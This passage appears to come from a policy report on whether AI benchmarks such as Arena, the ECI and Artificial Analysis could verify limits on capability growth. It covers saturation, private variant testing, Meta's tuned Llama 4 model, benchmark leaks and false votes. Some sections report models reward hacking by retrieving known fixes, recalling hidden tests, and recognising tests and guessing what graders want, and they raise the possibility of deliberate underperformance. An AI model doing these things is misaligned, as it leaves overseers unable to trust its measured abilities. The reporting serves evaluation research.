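The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

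WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Its results also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone unnoticed. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can most easily train models. Epoch AI acknowledges that the speedup may not extend to other work.

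These three results are therefore not fully independent confirmation of one another. They also cover mostly public models, so they wouldn't show an acceleration confined to unreleased models, although Anthropic keeps its own internal version of the ECI.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the leading models score so highly that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, the science test on which o1 had made a large gain, because it was saturated. Artificial Analysis now uses only 40 of the 70 questions in the physics test CritPt, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt.

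An average of fixed tests makes progress look slower than it is as models approach the maximum score. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 58 leaves 42 points for all future improvement on version 5. A limit of 10 points a year would become easier to obey as scores rose, and impossible to break once the top score reached 90.

The ECI has no ceiling, and Epoch AI can add harder tests without discarding the old ones. But the upper bounds on the strongest models' scores are the least certain. In the data that Epoch AI used to find the acceleration, the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had a score of 154.0 and a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is almost half a year of progress at the recent rate, and most of it lies above the estimate. A model also needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI. A model that made a very large jump might not get one until harder tests were available, which is a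 problem for a system meant to catch such jumps.

New tests solve the problem only if people can write them fast enough. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about building meaningful tests at the frontier.

### Changes of version

Artificial Analysis deals with saturation by changing its index, and it released nine versions in 2026. VentureBeat reported that the change to version 4.0 in January cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on version 4.0 in early June, 60 on version 4.1 a week later and 50 on version 4.3 in September. Anthropic's best published score fell from 64.9 in June to 58 in October, even though Anthropic was releasing stronger models.

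Smaller revisions change scores less. In August, when Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some answers, most scores moved by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7.

A yearly limit would therefore have to compare both models on the same version. That means rerunning the older model, which takes time and requires its developer to keep it available. Raschka (2026) warns against mixing versions and maintains a gallery of AI models. Six days after version 5 launched, only 15 of the 87 gallery models with Artificial Analysis pages had version 5 scores. The parties could instead pay to keep an old version running, but its tests would saturate. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale, which is closer to what an agreement needs.

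Epoch AI's scores change too, because each new result alters the whole fit. The shifts seem small. Between two of its published data sets, the scores of o1-mini, o1, o3 and an early Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points. An agreement could handle such shifts by allowing a margin and fixing the date of the data used for each decision.

### Several models behind one name

Outsiders usually test a closed model by sending questions to the developer's service, and they can't see what produces the answers. In one disclosed case, Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with extra safety guardrails, but some requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Its score therefore reflects a combination of two models.

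The effect on that score was probably small. Artificial Analysis found that the system switched to Opus 4.8 on 2% of the tasks in one test of office work, and Anthropic said such switches happen in under 5% of sessions on average. On an ordinary pass-or-fail test, switching on 2% of tasks could change the result by at most 2 percentage points. The share may well be higher on hazardous subjects, which governments would care about most, and the public score could understate the underlying model's abilities there.

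A developer could also combine models to get better answers than any one of them gives. The score would rise without a new training run, and a verifier couldn't tell from outside whether one had taken place. A single model's score can also vary widely with how long it works on a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost per task. An agreement with a 10-point limit would need to specify which setting counts and whether the limit covers the service or each model inside it. Otherwise, a developer's compliance could depend on whether it offers a more expensive setting.

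### Do equal gains mean equal progress?

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. The result shows who is probably better, but not by how much.

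The ECI's units come from the logistic curve. On a test with a slope of 0.1, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% each count as 10 points. A normal curve has a similar S shape, but it would make the last step about a fifth smaller than the first. Lewis argues that other curves can fit the data just as well, so the data don't show which intervals are right. He grants that the choice of curve alone would change the broad picture little.

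He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, just as reasoning models did. He calculates that tests released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the new tests favor what the new models do best, some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale itself. METR's time horizon similarly joins short tasks to longer ones, so its agreement with the ECI may partly reflect the same distortion. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

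Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and it is probably incomplete. GPQA Diamond and MATH both predate reasoning models, so new tests can't explain o1's gains over GPT-4o on them. New tests could still exaggerate the change in pace.

Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a limit of 10 points a year would let the time horizon quadruple annually. AI might go from one-hour to four-hour tasks in one year and, some years later, from one-week to four-week tasks. Both gains would be 10 points, but a government could reasonably find the second much more alarming.

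The parties could still agree on a unit by convention, as they would with FLOP, and revise X as they learned what a point meant in practice. Lewis's objection applies less to a rule that no new model may outperform a named existing one on an agreed set of tests, because that rule depends on how the models rank, not on the size of the gaps between them.

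## Private testing of many variants and publication of the best

A developer can enter an unreleased model in Arena's battles under an alias, see its score in private and decide whether to release it. It can do this with twenty versions at once and release the one that users liked most. The public sees only that version's score and can't tell how many others were tested. Picking the top scorer inflates the published score, so a verifier needs to know how large this effect can be.

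Singh and colleagues investigated the private testing of many variants and publication of the best in the same audit that counted Arena's retired models. Arena disputed the results, and some of the audit's numbers changed between versions of the paper.

### How the auditors traced the variants

The audit covered about 2 million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers. Very little of that data helped the auditors study private testing, because Arena appears to remove private variants' battles from the data it releases. So from January to March 2025 they ran a script that opened 5,864 battles on the site and asked the models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so asking this also kept the script from affecting the ranking. As a further precaution, the script asked a question every model would get right, such as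 what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

A variant with the alias "kronus" identified itself as Llama or as made by Meta in 73 replies, which leaves little doubt that it was Meta's. The evidence for some others is weaker. Only one reply links "unicorn-engine-4" to Meta, and "raspberry" named Amazon three times but usually gave no name. Models can also misidentify themselves. Arena's own researchers were testing six routers, which pass each prompt to another model, and five of them identified themselves as ChatGPT. The auditors recognized those from their aliases, but they could not trace another 14 variants.

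On the main ranking, the auditors attributed 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon, 4 to Cohere, 2 each to OpenAI and Nvidia, and 1 each to xAI, Alibaba, Reka and StepFun. Cohere's four were part of the auditors' own experiments. In about 500 more battles on Arena's vision ranking, where users ask about images, the auditors found another 16 variants from Meta, bringing its total to 43.

Meta's variants appeared shortly before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. In the version of the paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues describe one developer that tested 27 variants and then made one model public in second place. (Meta's high-scoring model also turned out to differ from the one it released to the public.)

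Three months of data can't show that Meta generally tests more than its rivals, since the period fell just before a major Meta launch. The counts are also probably too low, because the script didn't cover Arena's other specialized rankings. Private testing was certainly common, since LMArena had counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models by April 2025.

Testing could also be quick. On January 31, 2025, the Google variant "enigma" appeared in 34% of the 152 battles the script sampled. Arena had collected about 3 million votes in its first two years, or about 4,000 a day. At that rate, a model that appeared in a third of battles would receive more than 1,000 votes in a day.

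Singh and colleagues also point to a week in November 2024 when a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model displaced it on the 20th, and a different Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. They infer that Google was testing several versions in parallel, because nobody develops a new foundation model in a week. That seems likely, although a planned series of releases would look the same from outside. Either way, a verifier shouldn't count two new leaders from one company in a week as two large training runs.

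### Why the best of several scores too high

An Arena score is the model's true strength plus a sampling error, which is as likely to be positive as negative for a single model. A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the highest scorer tends to pick one with a positive error, so this best-of-N selection raises the published score even if the variants are identical.

Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1300, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. (That takes about 1,200 votes per copy against evenly matched opponents.) Any one copy has a 2.3% chance of scoring 1320 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true score, so a developer who publishes only that score can expect to report about 1320 for a 1300 model.

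The expected excess is always the standard error times a number that depends only on how many variants the developer tests. That number rises slowly:

| Identical variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | In Arena points, 1,000 votes each | In Arena points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |
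| 100 | 2.51 | 28 | 16 |

Increasing the number of variants from 50 to 100 adds at most 3 points to the excess, while tripling the votes removes over 40% of it. Singh and colleagues approximate the excess for N variants as the standard error times √(2 ln N), which is an upper bound. For the example with 27 copies, this gives 26 points instead of 20.

### Luck and real differences between variants

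New votes gradually correct a score that is too high because of luck. Suppose a model with a true score of 1300 is published at 1320 based on 1,200 votes, and then receives another 1,200. The new votes were not used to select the model, so on average they give it a score of 1300. The combined score is then 10 points too high, and after 12,000 total votes it is only 2 points too high.

But developers have little reason to test identical copies. Their variants usually differ in post-training, data mix or the random seed used in training, so some are better than others at winning votes. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of 27 should score about 45 points above the average variant. Real differences account for 20²/22.4²,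 or four-fifths, of the variation, so about 36 of the 45 points are real and the other 9 are luck, which new votes will remove.

The auditors and Arena disagree most about those 36 points. Singh and colleagues regard them as a distortion, because a developer that tests many variants can overtake a stronger rival that submits only one. For example, if a developer tests ten variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it can expect the best to be 31 points above their average. That would put it 11 points ahead of a single entry from a rival whose models are 20 points better on average. Arena replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

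Arena's ranking is useful to someone choosing a chatbot, because Arena's users do prefer the selected model and it doesn't matter to the customer how the developer found it. But a verifier can't infer a new large training run from the 36-point gain, because the developer may have achieved it by trying 27 variations of the last stage of training on one underlying model.

Private testing also affects comparisons over time. Suppose a developer tested two variants of last year's model and 27 of this year's, with the same spread as before. Even if the average variant hadn't improved, the new model's true score would be about 26 points higher than the old one's. Under a rule that required an explanation for any 100-point gain, testing more variants would by itself produce about a quarter of that gain.

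### How large the effect is on Arena

The second version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates of the gain from private testing. A summary box puts it at about 100 points from 10 variants, while the discussion of the simulation and the appendix put it at about 50 points from 20 variants. The 50-point estimate is the one to use, because the 100-point figure is probably left over from the first version. Arena complained that the simulation in that version drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width without simulating any votes. The revised simulation generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives no figure for the simulated gain.

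The smaller figure is also more plausible. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants would require their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so that two chosen at random would typically differ by 30. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of 65 and a typical difference of 73. But the 50-point figure still depends on how much the auditors assumed the variants differed. They couldn't check that assumption for the most important cases, Meta's and Google's private variants, because they had no access to those scores.

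"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports two small experiments on Arena itself, both with Cohere's vision models. The first tested two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with overlapping error bars of about 21 points either way. With errors that large, two identical models will differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more roughly a quarter of the time. The gain from selecting the better copy was only 8.5 points, half the gap, because the best available estimate of the model's true score is the average of the two.

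The second experiment compared two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere's internal tests had rated highly. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The error bars, about 20 points on the lower score and 27 on the higher, again overlapped. The difference could still be real, because the errors in the two scores will often partly cancel. If the bars cover 95% of the uncertainty, as is usual, the 38-point gap is 2.2 times its own standard error, and two equally good models would show a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points.

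A test this small can show that a developer may gain several places by choosing between two good candidates, but it covers only one pair of variants from one company, so it can't show how much developers usually gain. Singh and colleagues also describe the two scores as the extremes of what they obtained, and if they chose the pair for its large gap, the 3% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. They limited the identical-copy test to two entries to avoid taking more of the volunteers' time. A convincing study would need scores for dozens of variants from several developers, which only Arena has.

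### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the main claims, but not the number of variants attributed to Meta. Its best point was about the size of the effect. In a simulation that started from real votes, Arena found that a developer testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. That is close to the 14 points in the table above, and the auditors' formula gives 18 for the same case. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much a developer can gain by chance from testing many variants and publishing the best.

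But the 11 points account only for gains from luck. LMArena maintained that any sizable boost beyond that must come from substantial improvements to the model. This is true only if "improvement" means doing better with Arena's voters, who also reward attractive formatting.

LMArena also complained that the auditors had left out the error bars on the two Aya-Vision-8B scores. The second version of the paper includes them.

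LMArena responded to the fairness criticism by saying that any developer may submit as many variants as it likes if Arena has the capacity, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The comparison leaves out Meta and Google, the two heaviest users of private testing in the audit, and Cohere was submitting variants partly to study private testing. The nine tests do show that a developer that knew about private testing could use it. Singh and colleagues suspect that many didn't know, because they found no private variants from academic labs. That is weak evidence, since academic labs may have fewer models to test.

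The auditors had described private testing as an "unstated policy", but LMArena pointed out that its policy had been public since March 2024. In that version, LMSYS said developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating had settled. The right to test several variants was less clear, and LMArena promised to state it explicitly in future.

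LMArena also disputed the audit's figure for the share of open models on the leaderboard, which was 8.8% against LMArena's own 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from whether "open" includes models with published weights but restrictive licenses. The second version of the paper lists these models separately from other open models, and the two groups' shares of Arena's data add up to about 39%. LMArena's other objection was that the audit's experiment on training with Arena data measured the benefit with an AI judge instead of Arena's voters.

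Arena first responded on Twitter that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest score from testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing, because a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest. He wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores. Readers could then estimate the effect of luck from the number of variants and see from the scores how much the variants really differed. Arena's longer reply didn't offer this. According to The Decoder, Arena defended private testing, saying that if it helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

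Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere would benefit if larger rivals lost an advantage. They disclosed that Cohere competes on Arena. They said that while asking Arena why it showed their own model so rarely, they had learned that some developers were testing several variants. Arena had just turned from a volunteer project into a for-profit startup, as The Logic reported, and it needed the big developers' new models to attract users.

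The auditors' conflict of interest hardly affects the counts, because they published every alias with example replies and invited developers to correct mistakes. It matters more for the Aya-Vision-32B experiment, where they chose which variants to compare.

### The rules in 2026

Arena continued to allow private testing but changed how it labels the scores. In 2025 it promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. Arena's April 2026 policy applies a "preliminary" label to any model that a developer tested anonymously before release, even if there was only one variant. But it requires only "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number. The version in force in October kept both rules.

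The October policy sets no limit on the number of variants beyond what Arena's system can handle. Developers still receive the results privately and may withdraw a variant before its rating has settled. Arena refuses to pause or stop a test only when the model is public. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so private variants could appear in up to 80%.

A developer that wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If the models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released version. This makes it harder to swap models after the test, but the developer can still test many variants privately and release the one that scores best.

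A verifier could remove most of the effect of luck by ignoring preliminary scores, though this would cause some delay. To correct for real differences between variants, it would need the results of the variants that stayed private. Arena has those results but publishes scores only for publicly available models, as LMArena explained when defending its rules.

Private variants could also give a verifier some early warning. In March 2025, Arena users could come across Meta's new models before Llama 4 launched, and the auditors needed only a simple script to link them to Meta. But linking them this way depends on the models identifying their developer. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could train its variants not to do so, or have its own staff test them instead.

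If a high score led to an inquiry, some developers would probably use private testing to find a variant that scored low. By the same arithmetic, the lowest of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too low, and new votes would correct that. But if the variants differed as much as in the earlier example, the lowest scorer would truly be about 36 points below the average, and more votes would not raise its score. The developer could release that variant and keep the best one for its own use.

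## Models tuned for the ranking

A developer can also raise its score by training a model specifically for the ranking. In April 2025 Meta entered such a model on Arena, where it took second place, and released a different one to the public.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

On April 5 Meta released two models for download, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick with an Arena score of 1417. Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version" but did not explain that this was a different model from the one released for download.

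The experimental version ranked just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, people who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the Arena version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version dropped to fifth with style control on. The original style control did not correct for emojis, so fifth place may still have been too high.

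Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality people saw on services still setting up the new models. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. His denial may well be true, since a developer can tune a model to please voters without seeing any test questions.

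Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

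The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference. The Decoder noted that many models' scores were only marginally apart, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But anyone who used the ranking to judge how close Meta was to the frontier would have been badly wrong.

Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models at the time, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. Arena promised to update its policy, and it now requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical and to keep a ranked model available for at least 30 days.

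Identical models can behave differently if they get different instructions. Arena's April 2026 policy let a developer choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The October version no longer mentions this option. A system prompt can make answers longer or friendlier without further training, so a verifier checking whether the ranked model is the one people can use should also ask for the prompt.

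Meta may have substituted models on benchmarks other than Arena too. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had all the abilities that Meta's published results suggested.

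Other rankings measured the released model more accurately. By April 7 Artificial Analysis had scored it 49, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet but below DeepSeek V3 at 53. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page lists an ECI of 132, 15th among the 101 models tracked at its release. A verifier who compared Arena with either index would have had reason to doubt the model's second place on Arena.

Arena also couldn't have revealed Maverick's difficulty with long texts, one of its main weaknesses. Singh and colleagues note that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). On a test of understanding long stories, Maverick scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

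### Training on Arena's prompts and votes

A developer with models on Arena can collect the prompts users send and learn which answers they prefer. It can fine-tune a new model on the winning answers, or train a reward model to predict the votes and use it for reinforcement learning. The new model then gets better at answering the questions Arena's users ask and at writing in the style they like.

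Arena supplies some of this data deliberately. Under its October 2026 policy, Arena gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve the models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers also sees every prompt the model receives from Arena. In the period that Singh and colleagues audited, developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to rely on public data or request 20% of the data involving their models.

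The auditors estimated each developer's share of the data from the battles its models had played:

| Recipient | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |

Comparing two companies with 83 models is a little awkward because each company had many models of its own, but the data was concentrated. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it, 68 times the share of the leading academic and nonprofit labs. Two developers can receive the same prompt, since every battle involves two models.

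Old prompts are useful partly because users repeat themselves. In about 197,000 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by 20% on average. Only 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Memorizing old prompts would therefore cover few of the next month's questions, so most of their benefit probably comes from learning what kinds of questions people ask.

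To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They changed only the share of Arena data in the training mix and filled the rest with Cohere's own data on following instructions, mathematics, coding and other languages. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

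| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap to Llama, in Arena points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The third column shows the win rates converted with Arena's formula. If the gain carried over to Arena, this short fine-tuning would add about 200 points. Nearly three-quarters of the rise in win rate came from the first 30% of Arena data, so a developer that already trains on such data has much less to gain from adding more.

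LMArena objected to the AI judge, but the auditors had a reason to choose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. That correlation comes from comparing a group of models with one another, and it may not hold for a model trained on Arena's prompts. The 200 points are therefore a rough guide, although a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% over 500 prompts is far too large to be noise.

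It is less clear that the gain was specific to Arena. Fine-tuning on this scale usually adds little knowledge, so MMLU might have stayed flat whatever the data. A set of chat prompts from another source would have been a better comparison. The auditors also didn't test whether ordinary chat data would have helped as much as Arena's. They suspect that developers also use Arena data less directly, for example to decide how much weight to give other training data or as a pattern for synthetic examples. They had no direct evidence of this.

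### Leaked questions and familiar tests

Fixed tests are easier to learn because every model gets the same questions. If the questions and answers get into the training data, a model can recall a solution instead of working it out. A developer can also train on similar problems, which may improve the underlying skill or only make the model better at that kind of test.

Even the answer format a leaderboard accepts can change a model's score. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", and Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 36 to 43. Training the model to use the expected phrasing could have raised its score by the same seven points.

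SWE-bench Verified, long a standard coding test, requires models to fix 500 bugs from open-source Python projects and checks each fix with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the instructions didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled when the real software had introduced that parameter. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, and the best published score had risen by only 6 percentage points in the previous six months.

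OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID. This is good evidence that all three were trained on test material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. On that estimate, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 percentage points. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Others required details missing from the instructions, which a model might guess or remember.

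A model can also look up the answer during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix for 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. The model's score fell sharply when Jain hid the projects' history and restricted internet access. Even a fix that the model works out itself may be less useful than the score implies. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the software's maintainers reviewed fixes that had passed automated grading and would have rejected many of them.

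Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks drawn from private code to reduce the risk of leaks, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Other researchers then altered the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and compared scores on the original and altered versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% but stayed ahead. The altered tasks may be harder, so familiarity with the originals probably accounts for only part of the drop.

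The evidence of a leak is stronger for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a 10% weight in the current Artificial Analysis index. On 34 of 66 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 6 tasks for the earlier Kimi K3. When the researchers asked it to list the instructions for a task that calls for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, it included four vocal ranges found only in those tests, though a good musician might guess the usual ranges. In an earlier study, Kimi K3.1 kept applying hidden rules even after the researchers had changed the task to contradict them.

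Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) while solving them normally. If it would have failed all nine without knowing those rules, the leak added about 1.4 points to its score on the Artificial Analysis index. That could change its rank among closely matched models, but it is small compared with the 12 points that separated it from Claude Opus 5.5.

Leaks can affect a model even before post-training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examined four base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each one a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test, complete with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the coding test HumanEval this way, including a typo in the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over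 20 tests, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first to last, but it is probably too harsh, because it assumes that ERNIE couldn't have answered any leaked question without having seen it. If ERNIE could have answered about 70% of them unseen, it would still be first. That is quite possible, since these are mostly old tests on which the other three models also do well, so neither column gives a reliable order.

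### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when something suggests that it is being tested. In July 2026, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reported that Kimi K3 mentioned a grader, a reference solution or the design of the test in about 61% of its runs on the company's biology tests. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10 to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and zero for Grok 4.5.

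In some runs, Kimi guessed which result the test's author wanted and then looked for a method that would produce it. That might raise a score without better science, but the runs that mentioned the test tended to score lower and took about four times as long. Hard questions might cause both the lower scores and the speculation about graders, so awareness of the test may not itself have lowered the scores.

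LatchBio also removed every reference to grading from one set of tasks. Kimi still wrote about the test in 29% of runs, compared with 26% when the instructions made the grading explicit. It may have recognized the tasks as tests anyway, or it may write about graders whatever it is doing. Distinguishing between these explanations would require records of ordinary use.

The counts also depend on what a model writes down, because LatchBio used a keyword search. LatchBio suspects that other models are aware of tests but say so less explicitly, and cites Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2's reasoning about `edit_only`, which OpenAI published, included the remark "Hidden tests will check new behavior". A verifier therefore shouldn't treat a low count as proof that a model acts the same way in tests and in use. A model that recognized a test could also deliberately underperform, though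 LatchBio's results give no sign of that.

### When tuning is a real improvement

Tuning for users' preferences can be legitimate. People use chatbots to get answers they find helpful, and a developer that learns from many thousands of real questions may build a better product. Without any Arena data, the Cohere model lost to Llama more than three times out of four. The improvement that brought it level with Llama probably involved more than adding headings and emojis. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, users might have preferred it too.

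As with private testing, though, users may welcome a gain that isn't the kind of advance an agreement limits. The Cohere experiment suggests that a small model can gain the equivalent of 200 Arena points without any added knowledge. If a rule required an explanation for any 100-point gain, a developer using Arena data for the first time could trigger an inquiry through fine-tuning alone.

### Rank and frontier capability

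Tuning by one developer mainly distorts the order of models. Meta's tuning made it look like a close rival to Google when the released Maverick was well behind, but it gave no new information about what the best models could do. Leaks that reach all the leading developers can instead leave the order roughly intact while making all their models look more capable than they are, as probably happened on SWE-bench Verified.

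The DeepSWE results suggest roughly how large that second error could be. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which in Epoch AI's formula corresponds to a capability difference of 0.89 divided by the test's slope. If the slope is between 0.08 and 0.21, the values for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the difference is 4 to 11 ECI points, or three to nine months of progress at the recent rate of 15.5 points a year. A full index would be off by that much only if every test in it were equally affected and familiarity explained the entire drop, so the usual error is probably smaller.

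An error of a few months could still decide whether a developer appeared to break a limit of 10 points a year. But the error would usually overstate a model's capability, so it would cause unnecessary inquiries more often than missed violations. The main exception is a limit defined relative to a named model. If tuning or leaks had inflated that model's score, other developers' models could exceed its real capability and still appear to comply. The parties would need to test that model on new or altered questions before adopting it as the reference.

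## False votes

Anyone can vote on Arena, so anyone can try to shift its rankings without changing a model. A developer might want its own model to look better, and a government might want another country's lab to look more advanced than it is. Either would have to recognize the model in a battle and vote for or against it regardless of the quality of the answers.

### How far a false vote moves a score

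A false vote counts as much as a real one, so its effect depends on how many real votes the model already has. Suppose a model has won half of 20,000 battles against evenly matched opponents. Adding 700 false wins would raise its win rate to 51.7% and its rating by about 12 Arena points. A newly listed model with 1,000 votes would need only 35 false wins for the same gain.

Gaining 100 points is much harder because the win rate has to rise from 50% to 64%. That takes false wins equal to about 39% of the model's real votes, or 7,800 for the older model and 390 for the newcomer. A verifier who reacts only to large gaps is therefore harder to fool than one who reacts to changes of rank. But the newest models, which a verifier would watch most closely, also have the scores that are easiest to move.

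### The two studies of January 2025

Two groups estimated how many false votes it would take to change the ranking, both using offline simulations that didn't affect the real one. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers, whom they had warned in August 2024. The group first found that keeping models anonymous mostly doesn't protect the vote, because models have recognizable writing styles. Simple word statistics identified a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy for most of the models tested.

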